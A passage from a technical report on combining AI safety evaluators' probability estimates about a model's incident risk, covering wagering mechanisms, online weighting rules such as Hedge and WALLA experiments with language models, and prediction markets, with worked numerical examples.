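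The change reduces D's expected profit from 41 cents to about a tenth of a cent, so evaluators who expect to be near the middle have almost no reason to take part. It also means the organiser earns more when the panel disagrees, which is an odd incentive for a regulator who picks the evaluators and writes the questions.

The new mechanism also loses normality, so an evaluator can benefit when a rival's report moves closer to what that evaluator believes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three people with equal wagers report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The second person earns nothing, because the average of the other two reports is also 0.4. If the first person changes their report to 0.4, that average rises to 0.55, and the second person now expects a profit.

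For a small panel with secret reports, the original mechanism is probably good enough. Arbitrage becomes a serious problem when evaluators can see or predict one another's reports, and it lets groups of evaluators profit by colluding.

### Putting more of the wager at risk

In the original mechanism, E stakes $10 but can lose at most $2.76 given the other reports, and A can lose at most $2.38. The organiser holds the rest of the money for fifteen months, though E and A might prefer to make a side bet with it.

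*Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) cites a proof that no mechanism with fixed payouts can make honest reporting optimal, make participation worthwhile, protect the organiser from losses and rule out profitable side bets. Random payouts can meet all four conditions. In the paper's simplest scheme, evaluators receive lottery tickets in proportion to what a fixed-payout mechanism would have returned, including their wager, and one ticket wins the whole pot.

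After an incident, E would have a 30% chance of winning the $50 pot and a 70% chance of losing $10, even though E gave the best warning on the panel. A, who gave the lowest probability, would have a 15% chance of winning the whole pot. Each evaluator's average payout is the same as before, but few organisations would want to explain such a result to their boards. The paper acknowledges the high variance and suggests using the lottery only some of the time.

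Lambert and colleagues had already suggested a milder version in 2008. The organiser flips a coin, and if it lands tails, reports on the correct side of one half score 1 and the rest score 0, instead of receiving the usual score. On tails, E would lose $8 instead of $2.76 if no incident happened. Honest reporting remains strictly best because the usual score still applies on heads.

The paper by Chen, Liu and Wang also describes a technique that may be more useful for safety work. The organiser randomly changes the recorded outcome for each evaluator at a chosen rate, then corrects the scores so that their averages stay the same. The correction also works if the recorded outcome was already unreliable. Suppose the incident register misses half of all serious incidents but contains no false ones. When the register shows an incident, the organiser gives each evaluator twice their score for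 an incident, minus their score for no incident. When it shows none, each evaluator gets the ordinary score for no incident.

With that correction, an evaluator who believes the risk is 0.20 does best to report 0.20, rather than the 0.10 that an uncorrected score would reward. The corrected scores have a wider range, so the organiser has to scale down the payouts to keep losses within the wagers. The organiser also has to know how many incidents the register misses, which is hard to learn from the register itself.

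### Evaluators who learn from one another

The guarantees above assume that evaluators have *immutable beliefs*, meaning they wouldn't change their probabilities if they learned what the others thought. This is true of some experts, but a sensible evaluator might reconsider their probability on seeing that four other specialists are willing to bet against them.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem shows that people won't bet against one another for money alone if they start from the same beliefs, update them rationally, and all know that everyone else does so too. This is because an offer to bet is evidence that the other person knows something. People do bet, and Lambert and colleagues mention overconfidence and different starting beliefs as possible reasons. Racetrack bettors also bet for enjoyment, but that presumably wouldn't motivate a firm that evaluates AI models.

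Evaluators who think they know less than the rest of the panel therefore have good reason to stake nothing. Once they leave, the least informed of those who remain have the same reason to leave. The organiser could lose several useful verdicts this way that a simple average would have included. Some AI evaluators might also refuse on principle, since the AI Evaluator Forum's condition against payments contingent on findings, read literally, would forbid wagers too.

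Lambert and colleagues (2014) suggest that an organiser who consults experts can subsidise the pot. For example, the organiser could add a fixed sum and divide the larger pot in the same proportions. If the organiser adds $50 to the five $10 wagers, even A comes out $5.24 ahead after an incident. With only $10 added, A loses $0.86, so a small subsidy still discourages people who expect to do badly.

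The other way is for the organiser to join the betting. If the organiser stakes $50 on a probability of 0.10, then E, who disagrees, can win some of that money, while B and C, who report the same number as the organiser, get none of it. This suits an organiser who wants to pay only for reports that differ from its own estimate. But B and C get no subsidy even if they investigated independently, which would make their confirmation valuable too. Without any subsidy, five evaluators who all report 0.10 get only their wagers back.

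Learning from others can also make honest reporting slightly less than optimal. The size of the pot may be related to the outcome, and an evaluator's own report counts for more when the pot is large. In the 2014 paper's analysis, where everyone starts from the same beliefs, an evaluator's best report is

belief − Cov(own share of the pot, outcome) / (1 − expected share of the pot),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the evaluator's share tends to be larger when the event happens.

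Lambert and colleagues describe three bettors. The first knows nothing, believes the probability is 0.50 and stakes $1 for fun. The second always knows the answer and stakes $10. The third stakes $10 only after learning for certain that the event won't happen. A large pot is therefore a sign that the event won't happen, so the uninformed bettor does best to report 0.494 instead of 0.50.

That is a trivial error, and Lambert and colleagues show that such errors shrink as the number of bettors grows. But in a panel of five, for an evaluator who expects to contribute a fifth of the pot, their proof guarantees only that the bias is at most 0.25, which is larger than four of the five verdicts in the example. The real bias is likely to be much smaller, but the theory doesn't guarantee that.

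### Using wagers as weights

An organiser could use the wagers to set weights in a linear pool as well as payouts. If A, B, C and D each stake $5 and E stakes $20, E has half the weight and the combined probability rises from 0.21 to 0.36. The organiser would get the same figure by treating the other four as one evaluator because they shared the same test results. If E staked more because of that overlap, the organiser has learned something valuable from the wagers.

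The theorems about payouts take each evaluator's wager as given and show that the evaluator will report honestly. They don't show that this pool is more accurate than the simple average. Lambert and colleagues treat combining the reports as a separate step and mention simple averaging as a robust way to do it.

Whether a stake reflects knowledge depends on how evaluators choose it. For an evaluator who stakes m while the others stake b in total,

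expected profit = g × mb / (m + b),

where g is the amount by which the evaluator expects to outscore the others' wager-weighted average. If g is positive, a larger wager always brings a larger expected profit. If it is negative, a larger wager always brings a larger expected loss. E expects to outscore the others by 0.24, so when they stake $40 between them, E expects $1.93 from a $10 wager and $6.88 from a $100 wager. The best wager is therefore all or nothing.

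Under immutable beliefs, g is never negative for an honest evaluator, and it is positive whenever anyone disagrees. All five evaluators should then stake as much as they can, so their wagers reflect only how much money each has. If they learn from one another instead, the better informed may stake the maximum while the others stake the minimum or refuse to bet. The wagers then indicate who is better informed, but honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

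Differences in wealth can decide the result. If A stakes $40 and the other four stake $10 each, the combined probability falls to exactly 0.15 and the organiser releases the model. A can report its true probability and still expect to make $1.65. A large developer's preferred consultancy could afford such a wager more easily than a small nonprofit.

Overconfidence has a similar effect, because someone who is wrongly sure of 0.60 expects the same profit as someone with good evidence for it. This profit depends on how far an evaluator's report is from the others', so outliers expect to gain the most from betting. If the five could guess one another's verdicts and staked money in proportion to the profits they expected in the first table, the combined probability would be 0.34, whether E had found a fatal flaw or misread a log file.

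Risk aversion works in the other direction and can distort the reports as well as the stakes. Suppose E values every doubling of wealth equally and correctly guesses the other verdicts. E's best report is 0.58 if the $10 wager is a tenth of E's wealth, and 0.47 if it is all of E's wealth. Reporting closer to the rest of the panel reduces E's possible loss, so a cautious evaluator with an alarming finding understates it. Lambert and colleagues assume that people are risk-neutral when the stakes are small, citing a 1977 study of racetrack bettors by M. Ali. But small stakes also give evaluators little reason to report carefully.

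*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) describes a market that weights forecasts by the wagers placed on them. A buyer posts a forecast and offers to pay for an improvement, and sellers reply with their own forecasts and wagers. The sellers bet against one another, and those who beat the buyer's forecast also share the buyer's payment if the combined forecast is an improvement. An organiser who already has an estimate could use this to pay for better ones. The guarantee of honesty is weaker, however, because it relies on sellers not knowing enough about the other bids to profit from manipulation.

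In one of Raja and colleagues' invented examples, three sellers forecast a quantity, and one is confidently wrong. With equal wagers, the combined forecast scores 0.867. When the mistaken seller stakes the maximum, the score falls to 0.822 and that seller loses more money. Raja and colleagues use the larger loss to justify weighting by wagers. That is reasonable for a wind farm that needs a new forecast every day, since reckless sellers will eventually run out of money. But for a single decision about Model M, the seller loses the money only after the organiser has relied on the bad forecast.

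None of these papers reports a laboratory test in which people staked money that compares a wager-weighted pool with an equally weighted one. Lambert and colleagues ended their 2008 paper by asking how people would behave under such a mechanism. In these papers, the case for using wagers as weights therefore rests on theory and invented examples, and the theory is discouraging. If the organiser caps wagers at $10 to limit the influence of wealth, and all five evaluators are confident enough to stake the full amount, the weighted pool equals the simple average.

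An organiser with money for incentives can still use the payout rule to encourage honest reports and then weight those reports equally. Wagers would deserve more influence if evaluators had to stake their winnings from earlier questions, because their wealth would then partly reflect their accuracy.

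## Learning evaluator weights from payouts

If evaluators can stake only their earlier winnings, the organiser can use each evaluator's balance, which needn't be in money, as its weight. These weights change whenever a real question resolves, using only the verdicts and outcomes that the organiser collects anyway, whereas Cooke's method fixes the weights in advance from seed questions.

In the simplest version, each of the five evaluators starts with a fifth of the weight. After each resolution, the organiser multiplies each evaluator's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If Model M causes an incident, E's weight rises from 20% to 57% and A's falls to 5%. If it doesn't, A's weight rises to 24% and E's falls to 10%. This is Bayes' rule applied to which evaluator to believe. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation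 of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, show that betting can produce the same updates if honest evaluators stake their whole purse every time and the organiser scores them in a particular way.

The rule comes with a guarantee about *regret*, which is the organiser's total loss minus the total loss of the best single evaluator, whom the organiser can identify only afterwards. After any number of questions, an evaluator's weight is

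(1/5) × (product of the probabilities the evaluator gave to what happened) / (product of the pool's probabilities for the same outcomes).

A weight can't exceed one, so taking logarithms shows that the pool's total log score is never more than ln 5, or about 1.61, below the best evaluator's, however many questions the panel answers.

That result is strong, but it compares the pool with the best evaluator, not with the simple average. If the evaluators' errors offset one another, the simple average may beat every one of them, so a rule with low regret could still do worse than equal weights.

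An organiser who thinks 57% is too much weight for E after one question can use a gentler rule called *Hedge*. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η × Brier gap), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the weights. With η = 1, E's weight rises to 32% after an incident and falls to 15% otherwise. Researchers call this family of rules *multiplicative weights*.

### Evaluators who want more weight

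Evaluators may want more weight because it brings influence and probably future work. The news site FiveThirtyEight, for example, published ratings of pollsters and gave better-rated ones more weight in its forecasts. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, point out that a pollster with a low rating can lose business, so pollsters may report more extreme beliefs to improve their ratings.

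The Bayesian rule gives evaluators good reason to exaggerate. In a large panel whose combined probability is 0.21, reporting r multiplies an evaluator's weight by r/0.21 after an incident and by (1 − r)/0.79 otherwise. The expected multiplier is linear in r, so the best report is either 0 or 1. Someone who believes the risk is 0.20 does best to report 0, and someone who believes it is 0.60 does best to report 1.

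Hedge is less extreme, but it isn't honest either. Suppose an evaluator in a large panel believes the probability is b and reports r, while everyone else reports q. The evaluator's expected share of the weight is proportional to

b × exp(−η[(1 − r)² − (1 − q)²]) + (1 − b) × exp(−η[r² − q²]).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best report:

ln(r / (1 − r)) = ln(b / (1 − b)) + 2η(r − q).

The last term pushes an evaluator's report away from those of the rest of the panel. With η = 1 and everyone else reporting 0.50, an evaluator who believes 0.20 does best by reporting about 0.10. If everyone else reports 0.10, the same evaluator does best by reporting 0.25. Reporting 0.20 honestly is best only if the others also report 0.20.

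This happens even though the Brier score is proper. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, trace the problem to the rescaling. The total weight before rescaling depends on the outcome, so a good score raises an evaluator's weight more when the other evaluators have done badly.

In the panel of five, under Hedge with η = 1, E does best by reporting 0.75 instead of 0.60, which raises the simple average from 0.21 to 0.24. D is already close to the others' average and does best by reporting 0.19. Another common rule multiplies each weight by 1 − η × Brier gap. Under that rule, with the same η, D does best by reporting 0.34. An organiser can't correct for these distortions without knowing what each evaluator believes.

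They shrink with the learning rate. At η = 0.1, E's best report under Hedge is 0.61, which hardly matters. Mortazavi and colleagues credit Rafael Frongillo and others with proving in 2021 that Hedge is approximately truthful. Sadeghi and Fazel describe such a result for evaluators who care about being chosen in every later round. Over T questions, an evaluator's best report differs from its true belief by at most an amount of the order of 1/√T. This is much more reassuring for an organiser with thousands of questions than for one with forty.

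### Treating weights as wagers

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, found a rule that makes honesty exactly optimal for an evaluator who wants as much weight as possible after the current question. They treat each evaluator's weight as a wager in the weighted-score mechanism, but put only a fraction η of it at risk:

new weight = old weight × [1 − η × (own Brier gap − weighted mean gap of the panel)].

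Since the payouts sum to zero, the new weights add up to one without rescaling. With η = 0.5 and equal starting weights, the new weights would be as follows.

| Evaluator | Verdict | Weight after an incident | Weight after no incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 17.6% | 20.8% |
| B | 0.10 | 18.5% | 20.7% |
| C | 0.10 | 18.5% | 20.7% |
| D | 0.20 | 20.2% | 20.4% |
| E | 0.60 | 25.0% | 17.2% |

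E's report affects E's new weight only through E's own Brier gap, multiplied by −0.08. E therefore maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected gap, and under the Brier score it does that by reporting honestly. Reporting 0.75 now lowers E's expected weight by 0.18 percentage points. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) states the general condition that an update is incentive-compatible if it is linear in a bounded loss.

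The regret bound takes only a few lines to prove. The best evaluator's weight starts at 1/K in a panel of K and can't exceed one, so

(1/K) × (1 − ηL₁)(1 − ηL₂) … (1 − ηL_T) ≤ 1,

where L is that evaluator's gap on each question minus the panel's weighted mean gap. Regret is minus the sum of the Ls. Taking logarithms and using the fact that ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x² for x up to one half gives

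regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(ln K / T), which makes the bound 2√(T ln K). Regret per question therefore falls towards zero as the number of questions grows.

The bound falls slowly, though. With five evaluators and forty questions, it is 0.40 a question, which is worthless because always answering 0.50 gives a Brier gap of only 0.25. With 784 questions it is 0.09, and reaching 0.01 takes about 64,000 questions. These are worst cases, and real panels should do better. Hedge has a much stronger guarantee for the Brier score. If the organiser averages the verdicts and sets η well, its total regret is of order ln K, however many questions there are. Freeman and colleagues left open whether an exactly incentive-compatible rule could match that.

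Rare incidents cause a different problem. Suppose one evaluator always reports 0.001 and another always reports 0.02, and a hundred models pass without an incident. Under the rule of Freeman and colleagues, with η set for a hundred questions, the first evaluator gets only about 0.5% more weight than the second, so the organiser might as well have used a simple average. The Bayesian rule would give the first evaluator nearly seven times as much weight as the second. But a hundred models can easily pass without an incident even if the true risk is 1%, so the more optimistic evaluator would often not deserve so much extra weight.

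### Forecasting football

Freeman and colleagues tested their rule on a FiveThirtyEight contest in which the public gave probabilities for American football games. About 15,000 people took part in each of two seasons, but only 302 in one season and 375 in the other forecast all 267 games. The researchers drew random groups from those who did and compared the loss of several weighting rules with that of the best forecaster in each group.

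The honest rule performed almost identically to the multiplicative version with a factor of 1 − η × gap, so making the rule honest did not hurt performance in this test. Hedge beat both. But the researchers gave every rule the same reports, so the test doesn't measure any harm from people misreporting under Hedge. It also doesn't compare the rules with a simple average.

A simulation in the same paper suggests why that omission matters. It had 50 experts and 2,500 questions, and the best group of experts changed halfway through. The average of all the experts was already close to the ideal forecast, so every rule that averaged the reports easily beat the best individual expert, and the simple average would also have done very well.

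The honesty guarantee covers only evaluators who look one question ahead. Evaluators who plan further ahead can gain by misreporting, because their current weight determines how much weight they can win or lose on the next question. In a two-person panel, these possible gains and losses are largest when the weights are equal, which makes an evaluator who expects to do well slightly averse to risk. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which such an evaluator believes the probability is 0.7 but does better to report 0.699. They didn't know whether larger gains from misreporting were possible.

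Freeman and colleagues also describe a rule that encourages honest reports even from evaluators who plan ahead. After each question, the organiser holds a lottery in which better scores bring better odds, and the evaluator with the most wins so far gets all the weight. Repeating the lotteries many times and averaging the results gives a weight for each evaluator. This rule did worse than the simpler one on the football data, especially in large groups. Since the known gains from planning ahead are tiny, they recommend the simpler rule, which seems right.

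### Asking one evaluator at a time

Evaluations can be so expensive that the organiser commissions only one per model. Evaluators then want the best chance of being hired next, and the organiser never learns what the others would have said. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem, by analogy with a gambler choosing one slot machine at a time.

Freeman and colleagues adapted their rule by dividing the chosen evaluator's Brier gap by the probability of choosing that evaluator and counting every other evaluator's gap as zero, which makes each estimated gap correct on average. Every evaluator also keeps at least a small chance of being chosen. The scheme gives evaluators an incentive to report honestly, but its regret bound grows in proportion to T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary bandit algorithms.

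The slow rate is a weakness of this one algorithm, although for a while it seemed to follow from requiring honesty. Mortazavi and colleagues proved that the algorithm is that slow in the worst case, whatever its settings. Zimmert and Marinov then showed that subtracting a small correction from each estimated gap brings the growth down to nearly √T and keeps the algorithm honest. They also found a different honest algorithm that needs no division and does about as well.

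This matters more to theorists than to a safety organiser. For five evaluators and a thousand questions, the original bound is about 1,010, which is more than the largest possible total loss. The bound for the algorithm without division is about 570, which is still more than twice the loss from answering 0.50 to every question.

Sadeghi and Fazel extend the problem to organisers who hire several evaluators for each question. One of their methods adds random noise to each evaluator's past losses and hires those with the lowest totals. Gaussian noise can still allow misreporting, but Laplace noise, which produces extreme values more often, keeps evaluators approximately honest.

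### Paying evaluators to choose the right wager

All these rules give an evaluator one weight that changes slowly, even if it knows a great deal about cybersecurity and nothing about biology. Luo and colleagues want a separate weight for each question, chosen by the evaluator. Under the older mechanism, the best wager was all or nothing, which tells the organiser little. Their design, WALLA, adds a charge that rises with the wager:

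payout = wager × (own score − baseline − c × wager).

The baseline depends only on the other evaluators' reports and wagers, and c is a positive constant that the organiser sets.

Let w be the wager and A the *advantage*, meaning the amount by which the evaluator expects to beat the baseline. The expected payout is

wA − cw².

The evaluator's report affects A only through its own expected score. With a proper scoring rule, an honest report maximises that score regardless of what the others do or what the evaluator has wagered, so honesty is a dominant strategy. This holds even if evaluators learn from one another, which could bias reports slightly under the older mechanism.

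The best wager follows from setting the derivative, A − 2cw, to zero:

w = A / (2c), or zero if A is negative.

An evaluator who expects to do worse than the others should therefore wager nothing, and one who expects twice the advantage should wager twice as much. The organiser uses the wagers as weights.

Luo and colleagues offer two baselines. WALLA I uses the wager-weighted mean of the others' scores. It allows arbitrage, but nobody benefits when a rival's report improves. WALLA II averages the others' probabilities and scores the result. This rules out arbitrage, but a participant can sometimes benefit when a rival's report improves.

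Here is WALLA I applied to the five evaluators, with c = 0.5 and payouts in thousands of dollars. Each evaluator has guessed the others' verdicts correctly, keeps its own belief, and chooses its best wager given the others' wagers.

| Evaluator | Verdict | Wager | Weight | Payout, incident | Payout, no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.14 | 21% | −$70 | +$14 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 16% | −$37 | +$11 |
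| C | 0.10 | 0.11 | 16% | −$37 | +$11 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.07 | 11% | −$8 | +$6 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.25 | 36% | +$132 | −$119 |

The combined probability is 0.28. The organiser makes $20 if there is an incident and $77 if there isn't. In other cases the organiser can lose money, but never more than

(highest possible score − lowest possible score)² / (4c),

which is $500 here, however many evaluators take part. Doubling c would halve the wagers and this maximum loss while leaving the weights unchanged.

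With this baseline and the Brier score, an evaluator's expected advantage is the average squared distance between its belief and the others' reports. As with the older mechanism, evaluators that disagree more with the others get more weight, so in the table E has the most and D, in the middle, has the least. The payout rule gets evaluators to reveal how much better they think they are than the others, which is useful only if they judge this well.

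### Teaching language models to wager

Luo and colleagues let evaluators learn from their payouts how much to wager. They used four fairly small language models: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, and two models adapted to medicine, Aloe and BioMistral. Each model's probabilities came from its normal output, while a small added network set the wager based on the model's internal state. After each question, the network calculated from its own payout what the best wager would have been and adjusted accordingly. The organiser saw only the probabilities and wagers.

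In the first tests, the panel consisted of identical copies of one model, and only one copy had useful information. On PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research, the researchers gave the relevant abstract to one randomly chosen copy of Aloe. They measured *AUC*, the chance that the panel gives a higher probability of "yes" to a question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

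| Copies in the panel | Equal averaging | WALLA I | WALLA II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 84.5% | 79.9% |
| 12 | 63.1% | 82.1% | 78.7% |

A copy with the abstract scores 82.4% on its own. So even with twelve copies, WALLA I did about as well as an organiser who knew which one to trust. This is the best evidence so far that wagers can do what their supporters hope. It's also a very favourable case, since eleven evaluators had no special information and the twelfth could easily detect that it had an abstract.

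WALLA's probabilities were less well calibrated than those from equal averaging. With twelve copies, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 10.9 percentage points for WALLA I and 4.5 for equal averaging. This would be a drawback for an organiser who blocks releases above 0.15, because applying that threshold requires accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking.

A second test, on an artificial data set called BayesX, is closer to a safety problem. The starting probability is 0.1 or 0.9, and the private evidence moves it towards one half. The informed copy therefore appears least confident, like an evaluator whose investigation has changed "almost certainly safe" to "perhaps not". In a panel of four, weighting the copies by their apparent confidence missed the correct probability by 44 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for equal averaging and 9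 for WALLA I. With twelve copies, WALLA I's error grew to 24 points even though the informed copy always had the largest wager, presumably because the eleven small wagers added up.

Luo and colleagues also gave one of the four different models the right PubMedQA abstract and another an irrelevant one. Equal averaging got 74.6% of the answers right, and WALLA I got 81.2%. A rival method that trains a single network on the internal states of all four models reached 84.4%, but an organiser couldn't use it if the evaluators kept their reasoning private.

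### When nobody has private information

The gains were smaller when all four models saw the same thing. The next table shows accuracy on MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams), MMLU (a general exam collection) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). For ARC-Challenge, the researchers used wager networks trained on MMLU.

| Method | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averaging | 76.5% | 85.2% | 87.4% |
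| WALLA I | 81.2% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Best single model | 79.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Network with access to all models | 82.7% | 87.1% | 90.4% |

WALLA I beat equal averaging on all three sets but beat the best single model only on MedMCQA. Even there, a plain average of Llama and Aloe scored 81.8%, slightly more than WALLA I with all four models. The other two models were poor at medicine, with BioMistral right only 47% of the time and Gemma 63%. With only Llama and Aloe, WALLA I beat equal averaging by 0.3 percentage points on MedMCQA, 0.2 on MMLU and 0.1 on ARC-Challenge.

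When evaluators have no private information, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving bad evaluators less influence. An organiser can do much of that by dropping anyone with a clearly worse record, which requires perhaps thirty resolved questions and no wagers.

Adjusting the models' confidence to match their past accuracy also helped, raising WALLA I to 82.5% on MedMCQA and 87.7% on MMLU, ahead of the best uncorrected model on both. Correcting only Gemma's confidence roughly halved its average losses on MedMCQA, so evaluators have a financial reason to fix their own overconfidence.

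### What independent evaluators would do

However, Gemma was still losing money, which a sensible independent company wouldn't accept. On MMLU, all four models lost on average before any correction, though two of the losses were within the margin of error. In theory, no evaluator should expect to lose, because one without an advantage can wager zero.

The training method probably explains part of this. Suppose a model beats the baseline by 0.3 on half of a set of similar questions and trails it by 0.3 on the rest. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should wager nothing. But the best wager in hindsight is 0.3 on the first half and zero on the second, and a network trained to match those targets learns to wager 0.15 on every question. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method pushes wagers only gently towards zero, and say this encourages continued participation. Evaluators trying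 to make money would train differently, and some would leave. The experiments don't show how accurate the panel would be then.

The experiments also don't test whether evaluators report honestly. The researchers froze the models and trained only the wager networks, so no model could learn to misreport its probability. The claim that WALLA resists manipulation therefore depends on the proofs, which assume that evaluators' only incentive is their payout on the current question.

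The amount of training data is the most obvious obstacle for a safety panel. The smallest training set had about 8,000 questions, and a panel that handled forty a year would need 200 years to collect that many. PubMedQA supplied about 30,000 and MMLU about 93,000. The ARC-Challenge result is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a model can learn to wager on one set of questions and apply the skill to another. But both sets consist of multiple-choice exam questions. Learning on planned tests and then wagering on a serious incident would be a much bigger leap, with the same uncertainty as relying on seed questions.

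WALLA I also gives evaluators a reason to register more than once. The charge depends on the square of each wager, so two small wagers cost less than one large wager of the same total. If E registered twice and nobody else reacted, E's expected profit would rise from about $32 to $34, and E's share of the weight from 36% to 39%. The gain is small, but a developer can copy a language model for almost nothing.

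An evaluator can influence the decision by wagering too much. Suppose A works for the developer, reports its honest probability of 0.05 and raises its wager from 0.14 to 1.06. If the others don't change their wagers, the combined probability falls from 0.28 to 0.15 and the organiser releases the model. A loses about $420 in expected payout. The organiser could cap wagers at 1, since no honest evaluator would want to wager more when c is 0.5. With that cap, A could still lower the combined probability to 0.154, and a second evaluator with the same interest could easily lower it enough for the model to be released.

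## Running a prediction market among evaluators

Most of the methods so far ask each evaluator for a probability once and then combine the answers with a formula. In a *prediction market*, evaluators can trade as often as they like and revise their estimates as the price changes. The organiser creates a contract that pays $1 if Model M causes a serious incident and nothing otherwise. Evaluators buy the contract if they think it is underpriced and sell it if they think it is overpriced. Selling amounts to paying $1 minus the price for a contract that pays $1 if no incident happens. The organiser treats the latest price as the probability of an incident, so a last sale at 21 cents means a probability of 0.21.

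### Matching buyers with sellers

The classic design is the *continuous double auction*, which works like a stock exchange. Buyers post the highest price they will pay, sellers post the lowest they will accept, and a trade happens whenever a buyer's price is at least as high as a seller's. The winners' profits come entirely from the losers, so the organiser pays nothing.

This works poorly with five people. If the evaluators stick to their beliefs, E will buy at any price below 60 cents and D will sell at any price above 20. They might settle on 25 cents or on 55, depending on who haggles better, and the organiser would record 0.25 or 0.55. If E is busy that week, the price will end up between 5 and 20 cents. If the evaluators learn from one another's offers, the no-trade theorem applies and there may be no price.

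### A market maker that always trades

Robin Hanson, who also proposed decision markets, designed the *logarithmic market scoring rule* for markets with few traders. A program run by the organiser always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. Let q_yes and q_no be the numbers of contracts it has sold on each side, and let b be a constant that the organiser chooses. The program keeps track of a cost function,

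C = b × ln(e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b)),

and charges each trader the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of the next tiny purchase is the slope of that function:

price = e^(q_yes/b) / (e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b)).

Suppose b is 1,000, the price is 0.21, and E buys contracts until it reaches 0.30. Solving the price formula for the number of contracts gives

1,000 × [ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.21/0.79)] ≈ 478,

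and the cost function gives a bill of

1,000 × ln(0.79/0.70) ≈ $121.

E has paid $121, about 25 cents per contract. If an incident happens, E collects $478 and makes a profit of $357. If none happens, E loses the $121.

Those two results are 1,000 × (ln 0.30 − ln 0.21) and 1,000 × (ln 0.70 − ln 0.79). E earns b times the log score of the new price, minus b times the log score of the old one. Because the log score is proper, anyone who trades only once and has enough money does best to move the price to their own belief. E believes 0.60, and moving the price there would cost $681. If E is willing to risk only $121, the price stops at 0.30, and the organiser can't tell E from somebody who believes 0.30.

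The same formula limits what the organiser can lose. When the organiser adds up all the traders' earnings, the prices in between cancel out, leaving b × ln(final price / opening price) for the outcome that happened. The final price can't exceed 1, so the loss is never more than

b × ln(1 / opening price).

A market that opens at 0.50 can therefore cost at most $693, however many people trade, compared with almost $5,000 for paying the five evaluators by score. If the organiser opens at a lower price and an incident follows, the limit is higher, at $1,561 for an opening price of 0.21 and $4,605 for 0.01.

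Choosing b is hard because the right value depends on how much the evaluators will spend, which the organiser has to guess in advance. With b at 100, E could move the price from 0.21 to 0.30 for $12, and whoever trades last more or less decides the result. With b at 10,000, the same move costs $1,210, and five evaluators with modest budgets would barely shift the price from the organiser's opening price.

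### What a price means

It isn't obvious that a price is anybody's probability, or even an average of several. The economist Charles Manski made this objection in 2006. Suppose all traders have the same budget and put the whole of it on whichever side looks profitable. At a price π, each dollar buys 1/π contracts on one side and 1/(1 − π) on the other. The two sides balance only when

share of traders who believe more than π = π.

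For the five evaluators, the price is 0.20. E, a fifth of the panel, buys, while A, B and C sell. D is indifferent at that price and also sells. The price would still be 0.20 if E's estimate were 0.25 or 0.99, but the simple average would be 0.14 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. More generally, in Manski's model a price of 0.21 is compatible with an average belief from 0.04 to 0.38.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that few people bet everything they have on a small edge. Suppose instead that traders value every doubling of their wealth equally. Each then buys

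wealth × (belief − price) / [price × (1 − price)]

contracts, or sells if the number is negative. Purchases and sales balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other attitudes to risk and found that the price usually stayed close to the average.

Their reply seems right for most markets, but it gives little reason to prefer a market to simple averaging. If the five evaluators are equally rich and never change their minds, the price is 0.21, which is the simple average and could be calculated without a trading platform. If some are richer, they count for more, as they did with wagers, and a rich A could again get the model released. The price can be more accurate than the average only if the better-informed evaluators are richer or the evaluators learn something from one another.

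Over many questions, traders' wealth comes to reflect their knowledge, because under the formula above an incident multiplies a trader's wealth by belief/price, which is again the Bayesian weight update. On the first question about Model M, though, any gain must come from evaluators learning from the price.

### Markets against polls in a forecasting tournament

The largest experiments took place in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, covers two seasons, more than 2,400 forecasters and 261 events. The researchers randomly assigned people to a continuous double auction, where a leaderboard ranked them by earnings, or to a *prediction poll*, where they stated probabilities and the leaderboard ranked them by Brier score. Some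 poll forecasters worked alone, and others worked in teams that could discuss the questions.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters, then adjusted the result for calibration. Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, said in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac article *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* that markets are supposed to "always win" because they are the most efficient way to combine what a crowd knows.

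People in the polls and the market had seen different information, so the comparison can't show whether trading or information made the difference. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) used the same people for both. It covered 535 traders and 113 yes-or-no questions from the tournament's third year. Traders had to state their own probability estimate before confirming each order, and the researchers compared market prices with several ways of combining these estimates. Tournament Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the scale used for Model M's Brier gaps.

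| Method | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also extremised | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Mean of market price and the full algorithm | 0.210 |

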